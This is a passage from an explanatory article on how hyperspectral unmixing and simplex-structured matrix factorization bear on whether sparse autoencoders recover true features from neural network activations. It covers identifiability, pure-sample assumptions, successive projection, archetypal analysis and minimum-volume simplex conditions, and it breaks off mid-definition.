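# What simplex unmixing shows about recovering true features from model activations

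## Mixtures, simplices and feature dictionaries

Unmixing is the task of recovering the ingredients of a set of mixtures, and the share of each ingredient in each mixture, from the mixtures alone. Its best-known use is in remote sensing, where a hyperspectral camera on an aircraft or satellite records light from the ground in hundreds or thousands of narrow wavelength bands. One pixel often covers several materials, such as soil, grass and water, so the camera records a blend of their spectra. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of neural networks, face a similar problem. Each layer of a network computes a long vector of numbers, called an activation, for every word fragment or image patch it processes. Researchers try to write that vector as a sum of simpler vectors, each representing one property of the input. In both fields the ingredients are not known in advance,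 and a decomposition can fit the data closely and still get them wrong.

### The linear mixing model

Most unmixing work describes a pixel with the linear mixing model:

x = As + n

The vector x holds the pixel's brightness in each band. Each column of A is the spectrum of one pure ingredient, or endmember. The vector s holds each endmember's share, called its abundance, and n covers noise and modelling error. Bioucas-Dias, Plaza and colleagues (2012), in *Hyperspectral Unmixing Overview*, interpret an abundance as the fraction of the pixel's area that a material occupies. Abundances therefore cannot be negative, and the abundances of a pixel must sum to one. The model with these two constraints remains central to the field, according to *Hyperspectral Unmixing Hierarchies* (2026).

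The physical assumption is that light interacts with only one material before it reaches the camera, so the mixing happens inside the instrument because its resolution is too coarse to separate the materials. The assumption fails when grains of different minerals are finely mixed, or when light bounces from one surface to another before it reaches the sensor.

Suppose that in a two-band image, soil reflects 50% of red light and 50% of near-infrared light, grass reflects 20% and 80%, and water reflects 20% and 20%. Plotted on a graph, these are the points (50, 50), (20, 80) and (20, 20), the corners of a triangle. A pixel that is half soil, a quarter grass and a quarter water falls at (35, 50), inside the triangle.

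A weighted average like this, with nonnegative weights that sum to one, is called a convex combination. All the convex combinations of a set of points form its convex hull, which here is the filled triangle. A simplex is the convex hull of affinely independent points, meaning that no point lies on the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat through the others. Line segments, triangles and tetrahedra are all simplices.

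Every point of a simplex has exactly one set of weights, its barycentric coordinates. Knowing the three corners is enough to calculate them for the pixel at (35, 50). Grass and water both reflect 20% of red light and soil reflects 50%, so a red value of 35 means that soil has half the weight. The near-infrared value then shows that grass and water share the other half equally. Weights in a square are not always unique, because its centre is the midpoint of both diagonals and can be made by mixing either pair of opposite corners equally. In d dimensions a simplex has at most d + 1 corners, a limit that is important for neural networks.

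### Activations as sums of dictionary atoms

Methods for decomposing activations usually start from the linear representation hypothesis. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) state it as the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space. Adding the direction to an activation shifts the network's behaviour, and projecting the activation onto the direction measures how strongly the concept is present. In the strong version, an activation is approximately a weighted sum of such directions. They consider the hypothesis a useful approximation in some settings, because researchers have also found representations that no single direction describes well.

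A second hypothesis, superposition, holds that a layer with d dimensions represents far more than d features. The feature directions then cannot all be at right angles to one another, though they can come close, and a single neuron helps represent several unrelated concepts. Researchers do see neurons that respond to unrelated concepts, but these are weak evidence for superposition because they can also arise in networks that have enough neurons to give each feature its own.

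Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) put the two hypotheses to work. An SAE is a small network that researchers train on the stored activations of a larger one. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, write the common design in two steps:

z = σ(E(x − b)), x̂ = Dz + b

The encoder subtracts a learned offset b from the activation x, multiplies the result by a matrix E and applies a function σ that sets most entries to zero. This gives the code z, a long vector with a few nonzero entries, which are positive in most designs. The linear decoder multiplies each column of the dictionary D, called an atom, by its entry in z, sums the results and adds b back. Training adjusts E, D and b until the reconstruction x̂ is close to x.

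The original recipe keeps the code sparse by adding a penalty proportional to the sum of the code's entries. It also fixes every atom at length one, since training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the codes and lengthening the atoms, with no gain in sparsity. A popular alternative, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest entries. Barez and colleagues say that researchers commonly report values of k from 32 to 150. The dictionaries they describe have two to sixteen times as many atoms as the activation has dimensions. Such a dictionary is overcomplete, and it has too many atoms for them all to be corners of one simplex.

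Remote sensing also uses autoencoders. *Hyperspectral Unmixing Using a Neural Network Autoencoder* (Palsson, Sigurdsson and colleagues, 2018) trains a network to reproduce pixel spectra through a narrow middle layer with one unit per endmember. The decoder is a single linear layer, as in an SAE. After training, the decoder's weights are the endmember spectra and the middle layer's values are the abundances. Unlike an SAE, the network has a layer that divides these values by their sum, so that the abundances always total one. Its middle layer is also much smaller than the input, whereas an SAE's is much larger.

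### Why the data alone do not settle the answer

Put all the observations side by side as the columns of a matrix X, and their abundances as the columns of S. Without noise, X = AS. Now take any invertible matrix W. Then

X = AS = (AW⁻¹)(WS)

so the ingredients AW⁻¹ with the shares WS reproduce the data exactly as well as the true ones. No quantity of data removes this ambiguity, since the equation holds for every column of X. Lyu and Fu (2021), in *Identifiability-Guaranteed Simplex-Structured Post-Nonlinear Mixture Learning via Autoencoder*, list the kinds of prior knowledge that different methods bring in to shrink the set of possible W: statistical independence of the components, nonnegativity, bounds on their values, sparsity, and the simplex constraint itself.

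Independent component analysis, a standard tool for separating mixed signals, assumes that the source signals are independent. This assumption does not suit abundances because, as *Spectral Variability Aware Blind Hyperspectral Image Unmixing Based on Convex Geometry* (2019) points out, shares that must sum to one cannot be independent. More soil in a pixel leaves less room for grass.

The simplex constraint rules out most choices of W but still leaves infinitely many. Vu Thanh, Gillis and Lecron (2022), in *Bounded Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization*, show how to construct wrong ones. Let c be the average of the r true endmembers and α any positive number. Replacing each endmember a with (1 + α)a − αc moves it directly away from c, and replacing each abundance s with s/(1 + α) + α/((1 + α)r) moves it towards 1/r. The new abundances are still nonnegative and sum to one, and multiplying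 them by the new endmembers gives exactly the same data as before.

In the invented scene c is (30, 50). With α = 0.5, soil moves to (60, 50), grass to (15, 95) and water to (15, 5). All three are physically possible spectra. The pixel at (35, 50) now comes out as 44% soil, 28% grass and 28% water, with no error in the fit. A pixel of bare soil comes out as 78% soil, 11% grass and 11% water, and every pixel in the scene comes out with at least 11% of each material. Any larger triangle around the data also fits without error. *Dual Simplex Volume Maximization for Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization* (2024) therefore describes the factorization as never unique without further constraints.

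*Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this problem by comparing two methods for finding five topics in 1,683 news articles, where each article is a mixture of topics. The method with a uniqueness guarantee returned word lists that clearly match five news stories, including a strike at General Motors and a space shuttle mission. A classic method without a known guarantee spread the words of the 1998 White House scandal over several topics, so the topics it found were apparently still mixtures. This is the failure the algebra predicts, although recognisable word lists are weaker evidence than a check against known topics.

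A model is identifiable when the true ingredients are its only solution, apart from harmless changes. Reordering is always harmless because the ingredients have no inherent order. In a general factorization, rescaling is also harmless because doubling an atom and halving its coefficient leaves their product unchanged. The sum-to-one constraint removes this freedom, as Vu Thanh and colleagues prove for abundance matrices of full rank.

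Identifiability in this sense depends on the model, the rule for choosing among solutions, and a condition on the hidden ingredients or abundances. Fu and colleagues stress that the same data-generating process can be identifiable under one rule and not under another. They add that these conditions concern the hidden factors, and that researchers would much rather have conditions they could check on X, but such conditions are very hard to obtain. Most of the unmixing literature uses two families of conditions. One assumes that the data include a pure sample of every ingredient. The other assumes that the abundances spread widely enough for the smallest enclosing simplex to be the true one.

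### Linear, conic and convex models

The linear mixing model and the SAE place different limits on their weights, and the limits decide which wrong answers remain possible.

| Model | Weights allowed | Points the ingredients can make | W that still fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Any real numbers | A flat subspace through the origin | Any invertible W |
| Conic | Nonnegative numbers | A cone that opens from the origin | Any W that keeps all weights nonnegative |
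| Convex | Nonnegative numbers that sum to one | A convex hull | Any W that keeps all weights nonnegative and every total at one |

An SAE with a nonnegative code is a conic model whose code is also meant to be sparse. After the offset b is subtracted, each atom defines a ray, and an activation can lie any distance along it. The coefficients don't have to add up to a fixed total. They may sum to 5 for one token and 50 for the next, so they aren't proportions of a whole.

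The same difficulty arises in remote sensing when brightness varies. A shaded patch of grass has roughly the same spectral shape as a sunlit patch but a lower amplitude, so pixels scatter along rays and the triangle becomes a cone. Bioucas-Dias and colleagues describe a remedy that also applies directly to activations. They divide each data point x by its inner product u·x with a vector u, chosen so that the product is positive for every point. This puts all the points on one flat slice through the cone.

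The algebra is short. If x is the sum of zₖdₖ over the atoms, then u·x is the sum of zₖ(u·dₖ), and

x/(u·x) = Σ [zₖ(u·dₖ)/(u·x)] · [dₖ/(u·dₖ)]

The first bracket contains the new weights, which sum to one and are nonnegative if u·dₖ is positive for every atom. The second bracket contains the new corners, the points where the rays meet the slice. If the atoms are linearly independent, the slice is a simplex with one dimension fewer than the cone. With an overcomplete dictionary, the slice is a convex hull with more corners than a simplex of the same dimension, and the weights are no longer unique.

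The conversion has costs, and for activations some of them are severe:

- It discards strength. The activations (3, 1) and (6, 2) land on the same point, although the second contains twice as much of everything. Researchers can store the divisor separately, but the simplex itself no longer shows it.
- The shares depend on u. Take atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the activation (3, 1). With u = (1, 1) the shares are 75% and 25%. With u = (1, 3) they are 50% and 50%. For a patch of ground, area settles which shares are right. An activation has no counterpart to area.
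- Points nearly at right angles to u need large corrections. In a terrain image that Bioucas-Dias and colleagues analysed, the scale factors ran from about one third to 10, and a factor of 10 multiplies the noise along with the signal.
- The cone has to fit on one side of a plane. If a dictionary contains both an atom d and its opposite −d, no u has a positive inner product with both.

The last drawback is practical. Nelson and colleagues cite findings that trained SAE dictionaries often do contain near-opposite pairs, because a code restricted to positive entries needs two atoms to cover both ends of one axis. A simpler version of the conversion, common for nonnegative data such as spectra and word counts, divides each observation by the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Fu and colleagues warn that its derivation fails when the ingredients have negative entries, as the atoms of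 an activation generally do.

Adding the same vector to every observation leaves the abundances of a convex model unchanged, but a conic model depends on the position of the cone's tip. For an SAE, the tip is at the offset b, and the division makes sense only after subtracting the right offset.

### Stable answers and correct answers

*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two properties that researchers both call "identifiable". A model is statistically identifiable if any two of its best-fitting solutions agree with each other. It is structurally identifiable if every best-fitting solution agrees with the unobserved factors that generated the data. Both definitions allow for a permitted kind of transformation and a small error. Retraining tests statistical identifiability, but establishing structural identifiability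 requires either knowing the true factors or a proof that rests on assumptions about them.

If every run gives a result close to the truth, the results are also close to one another, so a structurally identifiable model is stable. But stable results can still be wrong. An algorithm that always returns the smallest triangle around the data will return the same triangle on every run, even if every pixel is heavily mixed and none lies near the edges of the true triangle. Bioucas-Dias and colleagues illustrate this case, in which the smallest simplex is smaller than the true one and its corners are themselves mixtures.

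Measured stability also depends on which transformations the comparison permits, and permitting too many makes almost anything look stable. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues compared two separately trained copies of Pythia-160M, a small language model. The average mismatch was 0.219 of the width of the representation space when they could only reorder the coordinates of one copy, and 0.131 when they could apply any linear map. Agreement up to a linear map is little evidence about individual ingredients, because a linear map is the ambiguity W that unmixing is meant to remove.

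The same work tests structural identifiability on four image datasets whose generating factors, such as the properties of the objects shown, are known. The researchers applied independent component analysis to the middle layer of an ordinary autoencoder. This raised a score for how well each learned coordinate captures a single factor from 0.39 to 0.65, where 1 is perfect. They used the known factors to choose the training settings, so 0.65 is a best case. The accompanying proof also assumes that the factors are independent, and abundances cannot be independent.

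For SAEs, stability means both that two runs learn the same dictionary and that they give the same activation the same code. In their paper on sparse autoencoders, Nelson and colleagues prove that some dictionaries admit two different encoders with equally good reconstructions but different sets of active atoms. For example, if the atoms are the four corners of a square and a code may use two of them, either diagonal pair reproduces the centre. This can't happen in a simplex, where each point has only one set of weights once the corners are fixed. They also call agreement between runs a prerequisite for recovering true concepts, and note that researchers can't evaluate this recovery directly without access to those concepts. In practice, SAEs trained from different random starting points often disagree.

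### What could count as a true feature

Even when surveyors can measure the ground that a pixel covers, the list of materials in it depends on the survey's purpose. Bioucas-Dias and colleagues describe a brick surface with mortar in the joints and two kinds of plant in the cracks. A surveyor with no interest in mortar may count brick and mortar as one material, whereas someone who has to clear an invasive weed needs a separate spectrum for each plant. Feature dictionaries can also be coarser or finer. A small SAE may have one atom for the word "bank", while a larger one may have separate atoms for investment banks and river banks, and neither dictionary is wrong in itself.

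Researchers cannot check a network's features by visiting a site, so they need another standard. When they generate the data themselves, or build a network around chosen vectors, those vectors are the true features. For ordinary trained networks, Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation predicts a concept and causally affects its expression. They propose three checks. Removing the feature should remove the concept from the network's responses, activating it alone should produce the concept, and the effect should not extend to other concepts. They also caution that a direction that passes may be only one of several structures that represent the same concept. For instance, a direction that steers a language model towards refusing requests may be only part of how the model represents refusal.

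Suppose the points in the invented scene were activations. The true soil corner is at (50, 50) and the false one is at (60, 50), both in the same direction from the centre at (30, 50). Pushing an activation towards either corner therefore moves it along the same line and changes the network's behaviour in the same way. But the two triangles give different mixtures for each activation. For example, the false one assigns some grass and water to a token that has none. Intervening on activations can reveal a direction that has no effect on the network, but it cannot show which of these two triangles is correct.

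## Proofs that rely on pure samples

The simplest recovery proofs in unmixing assume that each material fills at least one whole pixel. Under this assumption, the data in the invented scene must include a pixel at each true corner, one each for soil, grass and water. The false triangle has its soil corner at (60, 50), where no pixel lies, so it must be wrong.

### The separability theorem

The assumption has different names in different fields. Remote-sensing researchers call it the pure-pixel assumption and have used it since the 1990s, according to *Introduction to Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2017). Matrix factorization theorists call it separability, and some signal-processing researchers call it local dominance. *Memory-Efficient Convex Optimization for Self-Dictionary Separable Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021) also lists anchor words in topic modelling, pure nodes in community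 detection and specialized annotators in crowdsourcing.

In the notation X = AS with r endmembers, separability means that some r columns of S form an identity matrix, up to reordering, so each endmember appears as a column of X. If there is also no noise, the abundances are nonnegative and sum to one, and the endmembers are affinely independent, then the endmembers are exactly the extreme points of the data, meaning the points that are not mixtures of other data points.

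Every data point is a mixture of endmembers, so the convex hull of the data lies inside the simplex. With pure samples, every endmember is also a data point, so the simplex lies inside the convex hull. The two are therefore the same, and because a simplex has only one set of corners, the data determine the endmembers. The barycentric coordinates of each data point then give its abundances. In a conic model, a pure sample can be any positive multiple of an endmember, and the extreme rays of the data replace the extreme points.

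Noiseless data can rule out the assumption that every ingredient has a pure sample, but can't confirm it. If the data have more corners than the model has ingredients, at least one ingredient lacks a pure sample. But three heavily mixed pixels can form a triangle around all the others, and that scene looks just like one with three pure pixels.

### Finding the corners one at a time

The successive projection algorithm is a fast way to find the corners. Araújo and colleagues introduced it for chemical spectroscopy in 2001, and others have since rediscovered it many times. It has three steps:

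1. Select the longest data vector.
2. Project every vector onto the space at right angles to the selected one.
3. Repeat on what remains until there are r selections.

The first step works because a weighted average cannot be longer than the longest vector being averaged. The second works because projection is linear, so each pixel is still a mixture of the projected endmembers with the same weights. The selected endmember projects to zero and no longer contributes to the mixture.

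In the invented scene, grass is the longest vector. After the algorithm projects out the grass direction, soil is the longest at 36.4, compared with 14.6 for water. The scene has only two bands, so projecting out soil as well leaves nothing, and the algorithm stops without finding water. *On the Robustness of the Successive Projection Algorithm* (Barbarino and Gillis, 2024) explains that the basic version can extract only as many corners as the rank of A. A variant extracts one more corner by replacing the first projection with a subtraction, which moves the first selected point to the origin. The table shows this variant applied to five pixels.

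| Pixel | Position | Length | Length after subtracting grass | Length after projecting out water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | (20, 80) | **82.5** | 0 | 0 |
| Water | (20, 20) | 28.3 | **60.0** | 0 |
| Soil | (50, 50) | 70.7 | 42.4 | **30.0** |
| Half soil, half grass | (35, 65) | 73.8 | 21.2 | 15.0 |
| Half soil, a quarter each of grass and water | (35, 50) | 61.0 | 33.5 | 15.0 |

The variant selects grass, water and soil, in that order. Taking the three longest vectors at the start would have failed, because they include the mixture of soil and grass but not water, the shortest of the five.

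Two other well-known algorithms use the same geometry. N-FINDR looks for the r pixels that form the simplex with the largest volume. It starts from an arbitrary set and swaps pixels as long as a swap increases the volume. Vertex component analysis draws a random direction at right angles to the endmembers already found and selects the pixel that lies farthest along it. Some corner always attains this maximum, but a whole edge can attain it too, and then a little noise can make the algorithm select a mixed pixel. Successive projection avoids this problem by selecting on length, because a point partway along an edge is always shorter than the longer of its two ends. This is why *Smoothed Separable Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021) describes successive projection, but not vertex component analysis, as deterministically robust to noise.

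### Noise and outliers

The standard guarantee for successive projection, which Gillis and Vavasis proved, uses three quantities. Let ε be the length of the largest noise vector on any sample. Let σ be the smallest singular value of A, which is close to zero when one endmember is nearly a linear combination of the others. Let K be the length of the longest endmember divided by σ. Then, up to constant factors:

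if ε ≤ σ/(√r · K²), every endmember is recovered with error at most ε · K²

The guarantee weakens quickly as K grows. With ten endmembers, the longest of length 1, and K = 100, σ is 0.01 and the permitted noise is about 0.0000003 times a constant. Barbarino and Gillis prove that the K² in the error cannot be improved for three or more endmembers. The first selected corner has an error of at most 33εK, but later corners are worse because each projection can magnify earlier errors. Preconditioning, which first transforms the data so that the endmembers are closer to perpendicular, reduces the error for all the corners to the order of εK.

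A single bad sample can break the guarantee, because ε is the largest noise on any sample, not the average. Suppose sunlight glints off a roof and adds a pixel at (90, 90) to the invented scene. The glint pixel is the longest vector, so the algorithm selects it first, then water, then grass. It never selects soil, because soil lies on the line between water and the glint. Bare soil comes out as 57% water and 43% glint, with no error in the fit. N-FINDR also selects the glint, water and grass, because they form the largest triangle.

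Gillis (2019), in *Successive Projection Algorithm Robust to Outliers*, found this failure in a real image of San Diego. The standard algorithm selected eight endmembers, five of which were outliers, and the fitting error was 12.62%. Gillis's alternative tests several candidates at each step and keeps the one that most reduces the error over the whole image. With 20 candidates, it selected no outliers and the error fell to 6.03%. With 10, it still selected two outliers, but the error was only 6.63%, so a good fit is weak evidence that every endmember is real.

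### Parts of images and topics of documents

Remote sensing researchers used pure pixels before theorists studied what they guarantee. In 1999 Lee and Seung proposed nonnegative matrix factorization to find the parts of objects in images. The method splits nonnegative data into nonnegative ingredients and weights. In *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?* (2003), Donoho and Stodden studied when the factorization is unique and when it is correct. They showed that it is not unique if every entry of the data is strictly positive, because the ingredients can then shift slightly without making any weight negative.

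They also proved that factoring a collection of images built from movable parts has only one solution, apart from order and scale, under two conditions. Each part in each position must have a pixel that lights up for it alone, and the collection must contain every combination of positions. Separability can apply to either factor of a matrix, and here it applies to the ingredients, so the pure samples are pixels rather than images.

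Donoho and Stodden tested the theorem on 256 drawings of a swimmer with four limbs, each in one of four positions. Lee and Seung's code recovered all 16 limb positions, but faint copies of the torso appeared in several of them. The torso was the same in every drawing, which violated the theorem's conditions. Because every drawing shows the left arm in exactly one position, attaching the torso to all four left-arm ingredients can still reproduce every drawing perfectly.

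The uniqueness proof did not include an algorithm, and nonnegative factorization is NP-hard in general, so an efficient method for all cases is unlikely to exist. *Computing a Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2011) showed that separability alone makes the problem solvable in polynomial time. Its algorithm uses linear programming to check whether each row of the data is a convex combination of the other rows. The rows that are not, called loners, are the ingredients.

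Their version for noisy data requires every ingredient to lie at least α from the convex hull of the others. They scale each row to sum to one and measure distance as the sum of absolute differences. If noise shifts each row by at most ε, and 20ε/α + 13ε is less than α, the method recovers each ingredient to within 5ε/α + 3ε. With α = 0.5, ε must be below about 0.009, and the error is at most 13ε.

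Arora, Ge and Moitra (2012), in *Learning Topic Models*, applied the idea to documents that mix several topics. Earlier proofs had either assumed one topic per document or recovered only the space that the topics span. Arora and colleagues instead assumed that each topic has an anchor word, such as "soccer" for sports, that has a reasonable probability in that topic and almost none in any other. This assumption allows most documents to contain no anchor words. It is plausible when a vocabulary has tens of thousands of words and a collection has 50 to 100 topics.

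A short document is a very noisy sample of its topics, so the algorithm looks for anchor words in a table of how often pairs of words occur together across the whole collection. The proof requires many more documents when anchor words are rare: the number grows as 1/p⁶, where p is the lowest probability of an anchor word in its topic, so halving p multiplies that number by 64.

Real topics may not have exact anchors. *A Practical Algorithm for Topic Modeling with Provable Guarantees* (2012) describes a test on artificial documents generated from topics learned from real text. The original recovery algorithm made errors even with unlimited, noiseless data. When the researchers added an artificial anchor word to every topic, the error fell to zero, so the missing anchors had caused it.

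### Archetypal analysis

Successive projection and N-FINDR select individual samples. Cutler and Breiman (1994), in *Archetypal Analysis*, allowed each ingredient to be a mixture of samples instead. Their model is

X ≈ XCS

where the columns of both C and S are nonnegative and sum to one. The weights in C average data points into archetypes, which are the columns of XC. The weights in S average the archetypes to approximate each data point. The method chooses both sets of weights to minimize the squared error.

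Each archetype is a weighted average of data points, so it lies in the convex hull of the data. Cutler and Breiman prove that when there are two or more archetypes, the best ones lie on the boundary of the hull. *A Note on Archetypal Analysis and the Approximation of Convex Hulls* (2014) explains that if there are as many archetypes as corners of the hull, the corners are the only best solution. Archetypal analysis therefore finds the true endmembers when the data are noiseless and include a pure sample of every ingredient.

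Without pure samples, archetypal analysis places the corners too far inwards. Suppose the purest pixels in the invented scene are 80% one material and 10% each of the other two, so they lie at (44, 50), (23, 71) and (23, 29). If all the other pixels lie inside this triangle, archetypal analysis returns these three points with no fitting error, and so does the successive projection variant. The pixel that is 80% soil then comes out as pure soil, and the pixel at (35, 50), which is half soil, comes out as 57% soil and 21% each of grass and water. Collecting more pixels doesn't help unless some of them are purer.

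In *Archetypal Analysis for Machine Learning*, Mørup and Hansen (2010) give a medical example of this condition. They analysed a brain scan with 157,244 volume elements, each a mixture of three kinds of tissue, and obtained three archetypes that matched the expected behaviour of each kind. They note that this works only if averages of the observations can produce the pure tissue profiles. The match is encouraging, but they judged it by known anatomy and had no separate measurements of the pure tissues.

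They also prove that archetypal analysis is unique under a mild condition on C, but the proof compares only solutions with the same reconstruction. Solutions with different reconstructions can fit the data equally well. For example, if the data are the four corners of a square and the model has three archetypes, rotating a best solution by 90 degrees gives another best solution. *A Survey on Archetypal Analysis* (2025) describes the solution as not unique in general.

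Outliers are as harmful here as in successive projection, because they are corners of the hull. Some later versions let archetypes move outside the hull. *Non-negative Matrix Factorization via Archetypal Analysis* (Javadi and Montanari, 2017), for example, penalizes archetypes for their distance from the hull instead of confining them to it. Cutler and Breiman's method is the limiting case with an infinite penalty weight. Archetypal SAEs apply the idea to feature dictionaries, starting from the strict version and its inward bias.

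### What a pure sample would be for a token

For activations, the pure-sample assumption is that every feature occurs alone in at least one token. Subtracting the offset b from that token's activation would leave a positive multiple of the feature's vector. An ideal SAE would give that activation a code with one nonzero entry.

Sparsity and large text collections make pure samples more likely, but the number of active features per token matters far more than the number of tokens. Suppose that a layer has 16,000 features, each active independently and equally often, with an average of L active per token. The probability that a given feature is the only one active on a token is about (L/16,000) · e^(−L). If L is 10, a billion tokens contain about 28 pure samples of each feature. If L is 32, finding one pure sample of a given feature takes about 40 quadrillion tokens.

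A TopK SAE commonly keeps 32 atoms per token, but researchers choose that number, so it isn't evidence of how many features a token really has. Real features are also not independent, and some tokens may be much simpler than average. An SAE that uses 32 atoms for nearly every token can't be used to tell whether pure tokens exist, because it would describe even a pure token as a mixture.

A token might also be pure enough if its other features are weak, since they count as noise in the proofs. But the proofs hold only for small amounts of noise, and a larger collection of tokens also brings more unusual activations that an algorithm can mistake for features. Differences in feature strength are another problem, because the guarantee for successive projection requires weights that sum to at most one, and SAE codes have no such limit. Without rescaling, the longest activation may well belong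 to a token with many strong features rather than to a pure sample.

Some features cannot occur alone, however large the collection. If a network represents a golden retriever as a "dog" feature plus a "retriever" feature, "dog" can appear without "retriever" but not the reverse. Let the two vectors be (1, 0) and (0, 1). Tokens about other dogs lie along (1, 0) and tokens about retrievers lie along (1, 1). A method that looks for extreme rays returns (1, 0) and (1, 1), so it merges the retriever feature with the dog feature. If two features always occur together in the same proportion, the activations contain no information that could separate them.

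Components that every token shares cause the same problem as the swimmer's torso. A component of fixed size does no harm if the offset removes it exactly, but the average activation is the wrong offset because it also contains the average of all the other features. A shared component that varies is harder to remove. If every activation includes one component for the word itself and another for its position in the text, no token is a pure sample of either.

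Donoho and Stodden handled the drawings by assuming pure pixels instead of pure images. The equivalent assumption for a network is that every feature has a neuron that responds only to that feature. A layer with more features than neurons can't satisfy this. Their theorem also requires that the ingredients have no negative entries.

The pure-sample assumption is therefore unlikely to hold for a whole dictionary, though it may hold for some features. If every ingredient in a convex model is a true corner, an ingredient with a pure sample is still a corner of the noiseless data even when the other ingredients have no pure samples. But the data then also have corners that are mixtures, and the geometry doesn't distinguish them from the real one. High dimensionality makes the search even harder. Mørup and Hansen point out that the expected number of corners of a random cloud of points grows exponentially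 with its dimension. In a layer with thousands of dimensions, even slight noise can turn nearly every token into a corner.

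## Proofs for mixtures without pure samples

A set of mixtures can determine its ingredients even if no ingredient occurs alone. Suppose the pixels of a scene fill the middle of a triangle and reach along all three edges, but stop short of the corners. Extending the edges until they meet gives the missing corners. Successive projection and archetypal analysis can't find them, because both return only points inside the convex hull of the data.

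### The smallest enclosing simplex

In the 1990s Craig proposed a rule for remote sensing based on this idea: find the smallest simplex that encloses every pixel, and take its corners as the endmembers. The volume of a simplex with corners b₁, …, bᵣ is

volume = √det(BᵀB) / (r − 1)!

where the columns of B are the first r − 1 corners, each minus the last corner bᵣ.

In the invented scene, subtracting water from soil and from grass gives the columns (30, 30) and (0, 60). The square root of the determinant is 1,800, so the area of the true triangle is 900. The inflated triangle with corners at (60, 50), (15, 95) and (15, 5) also fits the pixels exactly, but its area is 2,025. Craig's rule rejects it, and every other enlargement of the true triangle, because the area is larger. The rule can still fail if another triangle no larger than the true one also encloses the data.

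Pure pixels rule this out, since any triangle that encloses all three true corners also encloses the whole true triangle. Fairly pure pixels are not enough. In the earlier scene, the purest pixels are 80% one material and 10% each of the other two. Those three pixels are the corners of the smallest enclosing triangle, which has an area of only 441. No pixel in that scene lies on an edge of the true triangle, because a pixel on an edge must completely lack one material and every pixel there contains all three.

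### Purity thresholds

Lin, Ma and colleagues (2014), in *Identifiability of the Simplex Volume Minimization Criterion for Blind Hyperspectral Unmixing*, worked out how pure noiseless pixels must be for Craig's rule to succeed. They measure a pixel's purity by the length of its abundance vector, which is 1 for a pure pixel and 1/√r for an equal mixture of all r materials. They then define two measures for the whole scene:

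- The best purity, ρ, is the length of the longest abundance vector in the data.
- The uniform purity, γ, is the largest radius, up to 1, for which the convex hull of the data's abundance vectors contains every possible abundance vector of that length or less.

A single pure pixel makes ρ equal to 1, but γ is high only if the scene has fairly pure pixels of every material. The value of γ never exceeds ρ and equals 1 only if every material has a pure pixel.

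For three or more materials, Lin and colleagues prove two results with the same threshold:

- If the true simplex is the only smallest one, then ρ > 1/√(r − 1).
- If γ > 1/√(r − 1), then the true simplex is the only smallest one.

The threshold is the length of an equal mixture of all the materials except one. These mixtures are the points where the largest ball inside the abundance simplex touches its facets, the flat faces opposite each corner (the edges, in a triangle).

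If all the abundances lie inside the ball, the true simplex can't be the only smallest one that encloses them. Any smallest simplex around the ball also encloses the abundances and is no larger than the true simplex, and rotating it about the ball's centre gives infinitely many others of the same volume. If the abundances instead surround the ball and reach a little further in every direction that the true simplex allows, the true simplex is the only smallest one. Any simplex around them must also enclose the ball, so it is at least as large as the true one, and a rotated simplex of the same size would cut off some of the abundances outside the ball.

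For three materials, the threshold is 0.71. The scene whose purest pixels are 80% one material has ρ = 0.81 and γ = 0.64, so it meets the necessary condition but not the sufficient one. These results hold for any linearly independent spectra, so even two very similar materials cause no difficulty when there is no noise.

With two materials, the simplex is a line segment, and the smallest segment containing the data runs from one extreme pixel to the other. So Craig's rule returns the right answer only if both materials have pure pixels.

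The threshold falls as the number of materials rises, from 0.71 for three to 0.33 for ten. Lin and colleagues suggest that the rule can therefore handle more heavily mixed scenes when there are more materials. But the length of a completely even mixture also falls, to 0.32 for ten materials. The ball also still touches every facet, so for each material, some pixels must contain none of it.

Lin and colleagues also describe a pattern that is easier to interpret, in which every ordered pair of materials has a pixel containing only those two, with more than half from the first. This is sufficient for four or more materials, but for three the larger share has to exceed two thirds. For r materials, the pattern takes r(r − 1) pixels, or 90 for ten materials.

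### A scene whose smallest triangle is wrong

An example with six pixels shows what happens on either side of the two-thirds limit. Each pixel contains a share t of one material, 1 − t of another and none of the third. The six abundance vectors are the permutations of (t, 1 − t, 0), and two lie on each edge of the true triangle.

The pixels are the corners of a hexagon formed by cutting the corners off the true triangle. On each cut side, one material has a share of exactly t. Extending these three sides until they meet produces a second, upside-down triangle that also encloses the pixels. The abundances at its corners are the three orderings of (t, t, 1 − 2t).

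We can find the second triangle's size by setting u = t − s for each of the three shares s. Inside that triangle, the values of u are nonnegative and sum to 3t − 1, while the shares in the true triangle are nonnegative and sum to 1. So the second triangle is 3t − 1 times as wide as the true one and has (3t − 1)² times its area.

| Larger share t | ρ | γ | Area of the upside-down triangle (true triangle = 1) | Smallest triangle |
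|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.825 | 0.812 | 1.96 | The true one |
| 2/3 | 0.745 | 0.707 | 1 | A tie between the two |
| 0.6 | 0.721 | 0.663 | 0.64 | The upside-down one |

At t = 0.6, one of the false corners has abundances (0.6, 0.6, −0.2), or 60% soil plus 60% grass minus 20% water. In the invented scene, the three false corners are (38, 74), (38, 26) and (14, 50). All three are physically possible spectra, and their triangle has an area of 576, compared with 900 for the true triangle.

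The false triangle fits the pixels with no error. The pixel that is 60% soil and 40% grass lies at (38, 62) and comes out as 75% of the first false ingredient and 25% of the second. All six pixels come out as 75% and 25% mixtures, so the false solution makes them look purer than they are. The false triangle would still fit if more pixels were added, unless one of them contained more than 60% of some material.

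### The sufficiently scattered condition

Matrix factorization researchers express the requirement on abundances in terms of cones. Let cone(S) be the set of all nonnegative combinations of the columns of S, the matrix of abundances. S is sufficiently scattered if it meets two requirements:

1. cone(S) contains every vector x for which x₁ + … + xᵣ ≥ √(r − 1) · ‖x‖.
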